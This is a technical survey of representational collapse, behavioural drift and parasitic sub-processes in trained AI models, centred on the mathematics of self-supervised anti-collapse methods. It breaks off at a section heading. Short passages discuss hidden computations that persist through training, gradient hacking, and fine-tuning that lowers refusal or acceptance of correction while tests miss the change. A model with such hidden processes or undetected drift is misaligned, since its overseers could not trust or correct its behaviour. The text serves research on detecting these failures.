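# Representational collapse, behavioural drift and parasitic sub-processes in trained AI models, and the conditions proposed to prevent them

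## What the three failures are and how each would show

An AI model can fail because of something that happened inside it during training, without any attack or misuse. Representational collapse is a loss of variety in the model's internal patterns, which makes different inputs hard or impossible to tell apart from those patterns. Behavioural drift is a change in the model's behaviour, values or goals away from an earlier state that its developers meant to keep. A parasitic sub-process is a separable computation inside the model that persists through training but does not serve the training objective. Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately, and no established theory covers all three.

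### Training in brief

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. The adjustable numbers in this arithmetic are called parameters. The list of numbers a layer computes for an input is that input's representation at that layer. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) uses h(x) for an image classifier's representation of an image x just before the final layer. The final layer computes W·h(x) + b, where W and b are its parameters, and the classifier outputs the label with the largest entry.

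Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data. Gradient descent calculates which small change to all the parameters would most reduce the loss, makes that change, and repeats. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent. Developers often add a term called a regulariser to the loss to penalise an unwanted property, such as large weights.

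Two parameter settings with the same loss are equally good by the training objective, whatever else differs between the networks. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two such networks can compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The probability it gives a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives each token based on the tokens before it, and training raises that product (Xie and Hu, 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller or more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are example answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement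 learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

### Representational collapse

A model's representations of a thousand inputs can be stacked as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the representations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Its ordinary rank is the number of directions with a singular value above zero. This rank is nearly useless for detecting collapse, because even a trace of noise along a direction is enough for it to be counted.

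Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, replaced the count with a graded measure. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

with natural logarithms. The sum is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they spread. Four equal singular values have shares of 0.25 each and an entropy of log 4, so the effective rank is 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.168 and an effective rank of about 1.18. The ordinary rank is 4 both times. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and they give a four-by-four matrix whose rows become more correlated as one number, ρ, grows. At ρ = 0 its effective rank is 4; at ρ = 0.9 their formula gives about 1.49, while the ordinary rank has not moved.

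*Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses effective rank as a primary diagnostic of collapse in joint-embedding predictive architectures, models that learn by predicting the representation of one part of an input from another part. Papers compute effective rank differently, so their figures are comparable only if they use the same formula. The original formula uses each singular value's share of the total. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) instead uses the shares of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values once the average representation has been subtracted. Squaring gives large values more weight, so singular-value shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give an effective rank of 3.60 by the original formula but 2.94 by the squared one.

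Effective rank also doesn't detect uniform changes in scale. Multiplying every representation by the same constant leaves it unchanged, so representations can shrink evenly towards a single point without lowering it. *SADL* (2026) therefore reports effective rank together with the scale of the representations, the average cosine similarity between representations of different inputs (near 1 when they all point the same way) and the prediction error.

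There is no universal threshold of effective rank for collapse, and *SADL* defines it by comparison. An exploratory audit flagged runs whose effective rank fell below half that of a healthy run at the same stage of training. A stricter criterion uses 10,000 resamples of the data and counts an event only when the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the run's effective rank to the reference run's lies wholly below 1. Neither criterion requires a constant representation, and the stricter one explicitly does not require the model to fail at its task.

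The comparison matters because effective rank also falls in healthy training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed two families of language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and found a rapid collapse early in pretraining, followed by a long expansion, in both. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) treats the search for low-dimensional structure in data as the common problem of the whole field, and on that view some sort of compression is the purpose of a network.

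It also matters which inputs go into the matrix. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes training a language model on time series (sequences of measurements). The model's effective rank fell only moderately on time series but sharply on text. The paper interprets the drop on text as the model forgetting directions specific to language. Someone who measured the rank only on time series would have seen little sign of this loss.

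A fall in effective rank is a sign of harm when it comes with a loss of ability. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained one model on eight Atari games at once. The model learned Pong and continued to play it well. On Seaquest, a harder game, its score rose for a while and then collapsed; effective rank dropped markedly, and the share of dormant neurons (those with activations near zero) jumped. Pu and colleagues diagnose a loss of plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning new things. Because the two signs appeared together, the experiment does not establish which of them caused the score to fall.

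### Neural collapse is something else

Neural collapse is a regular geometry that classifiers tend to reach late in training, and despite its name it is often useful. Papyan and colleagues found it by continuing to train image classifiers after the error on the training images had reached zero, across seven datasets and three types of network. The representations of all training images in a class converge on a single point, the class mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means become equal in length and spread as far apart as possible, so with C classes the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C−1). The final-layer weights W line up with the means, and the classifier comes to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

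Effective rank alone could make this look like a serious failure. With ten balanced classes, the centred representations have exactly nine nonzero singular values, all equal, so the effective rank is 9 even if each representation has hundreds of coordinates. Yet no two classes are at risk of being confused. The representations have lost the variety within each class, which the task did not require.

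Papyan and colleagues reported that accuracy on new images and robustness to adversarial noise improved as the geometry formed. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found the collapse on training images and not on new images from the same source, and in several of its experiments more collapse went with worse features for a different task. In one network in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), the strongly collapsed final stage also transferred worse, with an average error of 84% when reused on eight other datasets, against 57% for the less collapsed stage before it. However, it was better at recognising images from outside the training data, with a detection error of 69% against 91%. Collapse therefore seems to be often useful, but whether it helps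 depends on what the representation is used for next.

A third use of "collapse" is in "model collapse", where successive models are trained on the output of earlier ones and lose rare cases.

### Behavioural drift

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far those probabilities have moved. Measured from the new distribution to the old, it is

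KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(a) · log(new(a) / old(a))

where the sum runs over the answers a. Suppose a model used to refuse a certain request with probability 0.9 and comply with probability 0.1, and after fine-tuning the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1), which is −0.243 + 0.555, or about 0.31 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Zero would mean no change.

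The divergence depends on the direction of measurement. Measured from the old distribution to the new, the same shift comes to about 0.23 nats. It also depends on the reference distribution. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measures from the initial model to the trained one. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaces the earlier model with a distribution of human language, so its figure describes how far a model's written reasoning has moved from human writing, regardless of how its predecessor wrote. Length matters too, because the divergences at each token add up over an answer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) points to this as a natural source of broad drift in models that write long reasoning before they answer. At 0.002 nats a token, too little to notice in any one word, an answer of 5,000 tokens has moved by 10 nats.

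KL divergence does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so it also rises when a model learns to write better code. Its record as a proxy for damage is mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much of its earlier ability a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and losses on other tasks, and in some comparisons a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting.

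The more direct sign of drift is a change in the rate of a specific behaviour. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on mathematics or programming, then tested unrelated behaviours such as refusing harmful requests and accepting correction. Under supervised fine-tuning, 18 of 60 combinations of model and measure had shifted by their criterion, which uses a margin of five percentage points; 32 were equivalent to the starting point, and 10 were inconclusive. Counting changes of any size, 28 of the 60 rose and 30 fell, so an overall average would have hidden most of the change.

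A before-and-after comparison also needs an estimate of noise, because even an unchanged model gives different answers on different runs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", but "noise" is a better term because the model has not changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures it with a null test, which scores two independent samples from the same model and compares the scores. Until that difference is known, a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% is not evidence that the model has changed.

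Even a careful behavioural test can miss a change inside a model. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice in which up to three-quarters of the examples were subtly harmful. The model's answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice, but measurements of its internal state shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. With the reasoning step switched off, the answers shifted too. Elcock and colleagues also saw some behaviours partly recover during training while the representations kept moving away from their starting point, a case of representational drift.

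### Parasitic sub-processes

Collapse and drift have agreed measures, though they are imperfect. There is no standard test for parasitic sub-processes, and the following three conditions are only a working definition.

1. An investigator can ablate the process, that is, remove or disable it, separately from the rest of the model.
2. The training objective does not need it: with the process gone, the loss on the training data does not rise.
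3. It persists under further training on that objective, or returns after removal.

The first condition excludes computation that is merely inefficient, which any large network contains. The second excludes every useful component, and the third excludes leftovers that more training would have removed. A parasitic sub-process would show if ablating it changed some output of the model but not the training loss, and if it was still active, or active again, after another long run of training. The definition does not specify how the process survives. Gradient hacking, in which the process would steer its own training, is one of several hypotheses.

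Ablation is harder to interpret than this suggests. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when experimenters removed one attention layer of Chinchilla, a 7-billion-parameter language model, another layer increased its effect and made up for part of the loss. A useful component could therefore pass the second condition because other components compensate for its removal. The backup also looks suspicious, since it protects against damage that never occurs in normal use and so, in the paper's view, appears to waste parameters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains some of these cases differently. The compensating components it examined on a standard language task already opposed the other component in the intact model, and removing that component only exposes their effect. On that account, a part of the network that pushes against the right answer may belong to its ordinary balance, so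 this opposition alone is not enough reason to call it a parasite.

*Parasite Features* (2026) uses the word differently, for features that an experimenter can use to control a model's output but that the model does not depend on. In one example, intervening on a feature related to carrying the one in addition produced the intended change in the output, but the model did not need the feature to add. Such a feature need not be a process that survived despite working against the training objective. The result still matters when applying the three conditions, because steering a model through a component does not show that the model uses it. Only ablation during normal operation bears on whether the objective needs the component.

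### One failure without the others

The three failures can occur independently. If only the final weights W of a classifier change and h(x) stays the same, the model drifts without collapsing. Its answers change, perhaps greatly, but the effective rank of its representations does not. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) describes the opposite case, collapse without drift, using a mathematical model in which the distances between the representations of different labels can shrink exponentially. These distances never reach zero in finite time, so any change in accuracy tied to complete collapse would be practically unobservable over a realistic training run.

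A parasitic sub-process could leave both measurements unchanged. If it acts on one prompt in a million and shifts the answer by 5 nats each time, the average divergence over all prompts is 0.000005 nats, far below any noise floor. A sample of a thousand representations would almost certainly include none of the affected ones. Two failures can also occur together, as in the language model that lost rank on text while it learned time series, but a clean result on one measurement is no evidence about the other two failures.

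Different kinds of evidence also support different claims. A theoretical result holds given its assumptions. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* shows that its system does not collapse when the data are perfectly classifiable and can collapse when they are not. This identifies a possible cause, but not how often it operates in large networks. A controlled experiment can establish a cause by varying one thing and holding the rest fixed, as Kaplan did with the share of harmful advice. However, it does so only for the systems tested, which in Kaplan's case were two small open models in which he deliberately induced drift.

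Observation of deployed models is the only one of the three that deals with the systems people use. It can show that behaviour changed between two dates, but rarely why, because providers update models under unchanged names and outsiders cannot inspect the parameters. It is also a weak way to detect a parasitic sub-process. If Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are right that networks with equal training performance can differ in how they compute, a model could behave well on every test so far and still contain a sub-process that none of the tests has triggered.

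## Theory: training objectives that a constant representation would satisfy

Self-supervised learning trains a network on data without labels. In one common form, a developer takes an input such as a photograph and makes two altered copies of it, called views, by random cropping, blurring or recolouring. Both views show the same thing, so the network, here called the encoder f, should give them similar representations. For views x and x′ the obvious loss is the squared distance

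‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

averaged over the data. It has a trivial solution. Suppose f outputs the same vector c for every input. Then f(x) − f(x′) = c − c = 0 for every pair, and the loss is exactly zero, the lowest value a squared distance can take. The encoder has reached a perfect score and its representations carry no information.

A constant representation also satisfies the objective when the model predicts one representation from another. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. If every state has the representation c, a predictor that always outputs c has zero error.

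Gradient descent can also lead directly to this solution. For example, the encoder f(x) = wx has one parameter, w, and takes single numbers as inputs. Suppose the content shared by two views has variance 1, and each view adds independent noise of variance σ². The average loss is then 2σ²w², which has its only minimum at w = 0, so gradient descent shrinks w from any starting point.

Most other training does not have this problem, because the target comes from outside the network. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) point out in *LeJEPA* that labels keep a classifier from collapsing completely, and that a network trained to reconstruct its input has to retain information about it. Language model pretraining is similar, since the next token comes from the text and a constant representation could not predict it well in every context. Methods that compare one representation with another need a further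 condition to rule out a constant representation.

### Pushing different inputs apart

Contrastive methods add a penalty when different inputs have similar representations. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), is the standard example. Its loss for one view, called InfoNCE, is

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

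Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the two views of one input, the sⱼ are the similarities to views of other inputs in the batch, and the constant τ controls how much differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low only if s⁺ is higher than every sⱼ.

Suppose there are 255 other views and τ = 0.2. A constant representation makes all 256 similarities equal 1, so the fraction is 1/256 and the loss is log 256, or about 5.55. If the two matching views still agree perfectly but all the others are at right angles to them, the fraction is e⁵/(e⁵ + 255), or about 0.37, and the loss is about 1.00.

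This arithmetic proves that a constant representation does not minimise the loss, but not that training will avoid one. When all the vectors point the same way, every similarity is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero. *Centroid Spectral Coupling* (2026) proves, for a different self-supervised loss, that the constant output is not a local minimum either, because the loss always decreases in some direction from it. The paper adds that this does not guarantee that a real network will escape during training. It reports no collapse in its experiments, and suggests restarting from a different random initialisation if one occurs.

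### A predictor and a stop-gradient

BYOL, from *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), removed the comparison with other inputs. It uses two copies of the encoder and a small network, the predictor, which is trained to predict the second copy's representation of one view from the first copy's representation of the other. A stop-gradient blocks training updates from passing through the second copy, whose parameters instead follow a slow moving average of the first copy's. SimSiam, from Chen and He's *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2021), dropped the moving average and used the same encoder on both sides. A constant representation c still satisfies both objectives perfectly, since the predictor only has to map c to c.

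Chen and He removed the remaining parts one at a time. With all of them in place, a linear classifier trained on SimSiam's representations reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, the outputs stopped varying between inputs, and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance. Removing the predictor also gave 0.1%, and freezing it at random weights gave 1.5%. These results show that SimSiam needs both the stop-gradient and the predictor, but not why.

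Tian, Chen and Ganguli offered an explanation in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021), using linear networks simple enough to analyse by hand. The one-parameter encoder from above is enough to see the idea. Add a predictor that multiplies by p, so that the loss is ½(p·w·x − w·x′)². Because of the stop-gradient, the second w counts as a fixed number when gradient descent computes the update. Add weight decay of strength η, a regulariser that pulls each parameter towards zero. Over time the parameters then change at the rates

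dw/dt = p·w·(1 − (1+σ²)p) − η·w

dp/dt = w²·(1 − (1+σ²)p) − η·p

Taking the predictor away amounts to fixing p at 1. The first equation becomes dw/dt = −(σ² + η)w, and w decays to zero. If the predictor stays and the stop-gradient goes, the updates also pass through the second w, and the equation becomes

dw/dt = −[(1+σ²)(1+p²) − 2p]·w − η·w

The bracket is positive for every p, so w decays to zero again.

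With both parts present, w grows whenever p·(1 − (1+σ²)p) is greater than η. This requires weak weight decay and a p that is neither too close to zero nor too large. The two equations also make the gap between w² and p² shrink towards zero. Once they are equal, one equation describes everything:

dp/dt = p²(1 − (1+σ²)p) − η·p

For σ² = 0.25 and η = 0.1, this rate is zero at p = 0, 0.117 and 0.683. A run that starts above 0.117 settles at 0.683 and keeps its signal, while a run that starts between 0 and 0.117 collapses. If η is above 0.2, the rate is zero only at p = 0, and every run collapses.

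So even in this simple model the predictor and stop-gradient only make collapse avoidable, and the outcome depends on the starting point and the weight decay. The analysis by Tian and colleagues covers linear networks with many dimensions under simplifying assumptions about the data and the predictor. It leaves out nonlinear layers and the rescaling of vectors to a standard length, which both BYOL and SimSiam use. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* comes to a compatible result from a different starting point. In its equations, a stop-gradient combined with a shared projection layer permits solutions in which the classes stay apart, and a linear teacher–student network behaves similarly. The condition was therefore a discovery by trial, and its explanation has a proof only in simplified models. (A stop-gradient could also shelter a parasitic sub-process, a possibility that belongs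 to the theory of such processes.)

### Dimensional collapse

The collapse discussed so far is complete, meaning that all inputs end up at one point. In dimensional collapse, the inputs remain distinct, but their representations occupy only some of the available directions, so the effective rank is low. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) reports this in contrastive training, even though such training pushes different inputs apart, and traces it to two mechanisms in linear networks.

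One mechanism is strong augmentation, meaning large random changes between views. In a single-layer linear network, the weights along a direction grow if the data vary more along it than the augmentation does, with both variances weighted by the loss. If the augmentation varies more, the weights shrink towards zero and the direction disappears. The other mechanism requires more than one layer but not strong augmentation. Each layer's strength along a direction multiplies the other layer's growth along it, so directions that start strong grow disproportionately fast and weak ones fall far behind. Both proofs assume linear networks and make further simplifying assumptions.

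SimCLR and many related methods place a small network called a projector between the encoder and the loss, and discard it after training. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR with and without one. Without it, the singular values of the encoder's output fell off sharply, and nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, was 52.8%, compared with 56.3% with it. The layer just before the encoder's last one had almost the same spectrum either way. They infer that rank drops mainly in whichever layer feeds the loss, and that a projector takes this position in place of the encoder. This partly explains why projectors help, which people had already found by trial.

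### Redundancy reduction and VICReg

Other methods act on the coordinates of the representation directly. Barlow Twins (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) computes the correlation Cᵢⱼ, across a batch, between coordinate i in one view and coordinate j in the other. Its loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different coordinates. The first part requires each coordinate to agree across the two views. The second penalises coordinates that repeat each other, which is why the method's name for its aim is redundancy reduction. A constant coordinate has no variance and so no defined correlation; if the code sets that correlation to zero, each such coordinate costs a full 1.

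VICReg (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2022) replaces correlations with three separate terms for variance, invariance and covariance. For a batch of n inputs and representations with d coordinates, they are:

- invariance: the average of ‖z − z′‖² over the batch, where z and z′ are the representations of the two views;
- variance: the average over coordinates of max(0, 1 − √(Var + 0.0001)), which is a penalty on any coordinate whose standard deviation is below about 1;
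- covariance: the sum of the squared covariances between different coordinates, divided by d.

Each view has its own variance and covariance terms. The standard weights are 25 for invariance, 25 for variance and 1 for covariance.

This example uses four inputs, each with two views, and represents each view by two coordinates. In a completely collapsed batch, all eight vectors are the same. In a dimensionally collapsed batch, the second coordinate copies the first, so two inputs sit at (1, 1) and two at (−1, −1), and the two views of each input are identical. In a healthy batch, the inputs sit at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second view moves each of them by 0.1 along the first coordinate. The table gives the terms before weighting, with both views added together, and the weighted total.

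| Batch | Invariance | Variance | Covariance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors the same | 0 | 1.98 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Second coordinate copies the first | 0 | 0 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Four separate corners | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the constant batch, each standard deviation is zero, so each coordinate has a variance penalty of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 in each view, and the variance term alone makes the loss large. The copied coordinate meets the variance requirement because its values are ±1 like the others. However, its covariance with the original is 4/3, which adds (4/3)² = 1.78 for each view and gives the 3.56. The healthy batch is the only one with a nonzero invariance term, but its total loss is by far the lowest.

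A batch whose variance and covariance penalties are both zero therefore has uncorrelated coordinates, each with a standard deviation close to 1 or higher, so it uses all d directions. This proof covers only batches that reach zero penalty and only the vectors the penalty applies to. Those are normally the projector's outputs, whereas later tasks use the encoder's. Manna and colleagues measured both in SimCLR, whose loss also discourages correlated coordinates, and found low correlation at the projector's output but not at the encoder's. They also found that the singular values of Barlow Twins without a projector fell even more steeply than SimCLR's.

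Uncorrelated coordinates can also depend on each other in ways that covariance does not measure. Let the first coordinate follow a standard bell curve, and let the second be the same number with a random sign. Both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg does not penalise them, yet the first coordinate determines the second except for its sign. The points form an X when plotted. Balestriero and LeCun use a distribution of this shape to argue for a stricter target. They also prove that matching any finite number of moments (averages of powers, such as the mean and the variance) does not guarantee that two distributions are the same.

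### LeJEPA and the Gaussian target

LeJEPA is a training method for joint-embedding predictive architectures. Balestriero and LeCun first ask which distribution representations should have when their later use is unknown. They answer that it should be an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction and no correlation between directions.

The argument starts with a linear probe, a linear model fitted to the finished representations for a new task. The total variance of the representations is held fixed, and the question is how to divide it among the directions. If the probe has no regulariser, the variance of its fitted coefficients is proportional to the sum of 1/v over the directions, where v is the variance along each one. This sum is smallest when the variance is divided equally. For two directions, variances of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while 1.8 and 0.2 give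 about 5.56, because the coefficient for the weak direction is estimated less precisely. If the probe has a regulariser, any unequal division makes it more biased on at least one task than an equal division would.

To argue for a Gaussian specifically, rather than any distribution with equal spread in every direction, Balestriero and LeCun analyse probes that predict by averaging over nearby examples. Subject to regularity conditions, they prove that among all distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the leading part of the squared bias for nearest-neighbour probes, and an upper bound on it for kernel probes. The theorem is limited to these probes and a fixed total variance, and part of it concerns the worst possible task. A developer who knew something about the later tasks might do better with another distribution.

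The regulariser that enforces the target is SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation. It works in three steps:

1. Draw random directions, called slices, and project every representation in the batch onto each of them, which gives a list of single numbers per slice.
2. For each list compute the characteristic function, the average of e^(itu) over its numbers u. This function of t determines a distribution completely, and for a standard bell curve it equals e^(−t²/2).
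3. Add up the squared gap between the two functions over a range of t, multiply by the batch size, and average over the slices.

SIGReg's justification is the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are identical if their projections onto every direction match. SIGReg easily detects complete collapse. If all 256 vectors in a batch are zero, their characteristic function is 1 everywhere, and the penalty is about 105 with the weighting in the published code. Any other constant scores at least as high, while a Gaussian sample averages about 1.06.

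The full loss is the prediction error plus SIGReg, with one weight to balance them and no predictor, stop-gradient or moving-average copy. Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 network designs this way on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy. *LeCellModel* (2026) applied the method to gene-expression data with SIGReg as its only protection against collapse, and reports that training was less stable when VICReg replaced it. The experiments are good evidence that SIGReg prevents complete collapse in practice. Balestriero and LeCun's larger claim, that LeJEPA eliminates collapse by construction, also has to hold for dimensional collapse at realistic batch sizes.

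### Tests and objections in 2026

In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) examined whether the statistical test underlying SIGReg, at the usual 5% level, could tell batches confined to a lower-dimensional subspace from real Gaussian samples. Each batch had 256 vectors with 64 coordinates, and they moved the vectors within the subspace to minimise SIGReg. When the batches used 48 of the 64 dimensions, all of them passed the test and had lower SIGReg scores than any of the real samples. When they used 32, 90% still passed.

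The reason is sampling noise. In a batch confined to r of d dimensions, the variance differs from slice to slice, with a spread that Das and Chaudhari calculate as 2(d−r)/(r(d+2)). For 48 of 64 dimensions this is about 0.010. But the measured variance of 256 random numbers fluctuates with a spread of about 2/256, or 0.008, so the missing dimensions are hard to detect. Using more slices does not help, because it changes neither number. With a batch of 1,024, the noise falls to 0.002 and the test rejects the confined batches. The Cramér–Wold theorem still holds, but it applies to whole distributions and every possible direction, while a training step has only a small sample.

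Das and Chaudhari also measured trained LeJEPA encoders and found that the effective number of dimensions stayed well below the full number throughout training. These encoders classify images well, so the shortfall is not a damaging collapse. However, the networks do not reach the state that the theorem about isotropic Gaussians describes.

They also object to the target itself, an isotropic Gaussian. When two views of an ambiguous image get vectors pointing in different directions, the prediction error grows with the square of the vectors' length. The easiest way to reduce that error is to give ambiguous images short vectors, which makes length depend on direction. Length and direction are independent in an isotropic Gaussian, so LeJEPA's prediction loss conflicts with its Gaussian penalty. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, averaged over three runs, SIGReg reached 78.92%. Separate penalties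 that enforced the Gaussian more strictly reached 79.98%, and dropping the one that enforced independence raised this to 81.00%.

Das and Chaudhari made these comparisons themselves and are proposing a competing regulariser, PolarReg, but their mathematical argument does not depend on the comparisons. If the lengths and the directions each follow the distribution they would have in a Gaussian with d coordinates, the mean squared value along every direction is within 2/√d of 1, however length and direction depend on each other. With 256 coordinates, that is between 0.875 and 1.125. A Gaussian distribution is therefore sufficient but not necessary to prevent dimensional collapse.

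The two papers also judge tuning by different criteria. Balestriero and LeCun call LeJEPA stable because none of the settings they tried led to collapse. Das and Chaudhari report that LeJEPA's accuracy on the 100-class subset varies by up to 7.7 percentage points depending on the weight of SIGReg. These results are compatible, since a setting can avoid collapse and still give lower accuracy than another.

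A Gaussian target can also lead an encoder to keep the wrong information. In *Good Views Are Not Enough*, Xu (2026) constructs an example with two scenes, each of which appears in two versions that differ in an irrelevant detail such as lighting. An encoder that ignores the detail can produce only two values, which fit a Gaussian poorly. An encoder that also records the detail can produce four and fit better. Xu proves that every encoder that ignores the detail has a loss above 0.4179, while one that records it has a loss below 0.3686. Every optimal encoder therefore separates views that training was meant to bring together. In a 512-dimensional version, where the coordinates must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, the total loss is 2.18 for the best encoder that ignores the detail and 1.27 for one that records only the detail. Xu designed both examples to produce this effect, and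 in the larger one two of the 513 scenes make up half the data, so the examples do not show that the problem occurs with ordinary images.

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* reaches a related conclusion for text. The variance of a representation is the sum of a part that depends on the context and a part that does not, and SIGReg constrains only the sum. Representations could therefore be perfectly isotropic and still contain almost no information about the context. Conditions against collapse guarantee that representations vary, but not that the variation is useful.

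### Four causes of a collapsed spectrum

Suppose an investigator examines a trained network and finds an output direction with almost no variance. Manna and colleagues worked out what could have produced it. They treat the last two layers as plain matrices, without activation functions or normalisation, so the output is h = A·B·x, where x is the vector of features entering the earlier layer B, and A is the last layer. The variance of h along a direction u is then

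‖uᵀ·A·B·Σ^½‖²

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. A product can be small because of any of its factors, or because the factors do not line up.

A network with two uncorrelated features and one output illustrates this. The earlier layer multiplies the features by b₁ and b₂, and the last layer adds the results with weights a₁ and a₂. If the features have variances v₁ and v₂, the output variance is a₁²b₁²v₁ + a₂²b₂²v₂.

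| Cause | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂ | v₁, v₂ | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights have shrunk | 0.01, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.0001 |
| Last layer relies on a direction the earlier layer barely transmits | 0, 1 | 1, 0.01 | 1, 1 | 0.0001 |
| Both layers together rely on a feature that barely varies | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| No feature varies much to begin with | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

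The output variance is the same in all four rows, so an investigator could not tell them apart from the output's spectrum alone, and would also need the weights of both layers and the variances of the features. Manna and colleagues use this to argue against an earlier method, WeRank, which regularises the whole network on the premise that collapse comes mainly from low-rank weights in earlier layers.

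Manna and colleagues go too far when they write that misalignment can cause collapse even if the earlier layer and the features are well-conditioned, meaning that no direction is much weaker than the others. Their own formula excludes this, because the last layer can only rely on a weak direction if there is one, such as the 0.01 or the 0.0001 in the table. The formula does allow misalignment to cause collapse when the earlier layer has full rank but some of its directions are weak, and that is enough for their conclusion that the spectrum does not identify the cause. The analysis is exact for linear layers. It classifies the places where variance can disappear but does not explain why training makes it disappear there, which they leave to future work. The strong augmentation that Jing and colleagues studied is one possible explanation for the row with shrunken weights.

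The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Manna and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps the rows of the last layer's matrix at length 1 and at right angles to each other. Applied to SimCLR without a projector, it raised accuracy on the 100-class subset of ImageNet from 45.82% to 46.82%, whereas WeRank's penalty on the whole encoder lowered it to 44.68%. Of the four cases in the table, the new penalty would repair only the one with shrunken weights. In the other three, the last layer's weights already have length 1, so the penalty would have nothing to correct and the output would stay collapsed.

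## Theory: how depth and attention make representations alike

A constant representation cannot satisfy the next-token prediction objective, but a language model's layers can still make its representations alike. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that keep a separate representation for each token of a text and update all of them at every layer. When the tokens of one text end up with nearly the same representation, researchers call it rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all equal has rank 1.

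### Attention as a weighted average

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head compares that token's query vector with the key vector of every token it may draw on. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of a third set of vectors, called values. Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the representations. Each layer runs several heads in parallel.

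Suppose a text has two tokens, the values equal the representations, and each token gets a weight of 0.7 for itself and 0.3 for the other:

x₁′ = 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂

x₂′ = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂

The average of x₁ and x₂ stays the same, but their difference becomes x₁′ − x₂′ = 0.4(x₁ − x₂). After five such layers, about 1% of the original difference remains (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01).

Real transformers also add each layer's input to its output, which is called a skip connection. The difference then grows by a factor of 1.4 per layer, but the average doubles. Relative to the average, the difference shrinks to 0.7 times its previous size with each layer, and about 17% of it remains after five layers. In this example, the skip connection slows the loss but doesn't stop it.

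### The theorem on pure attention

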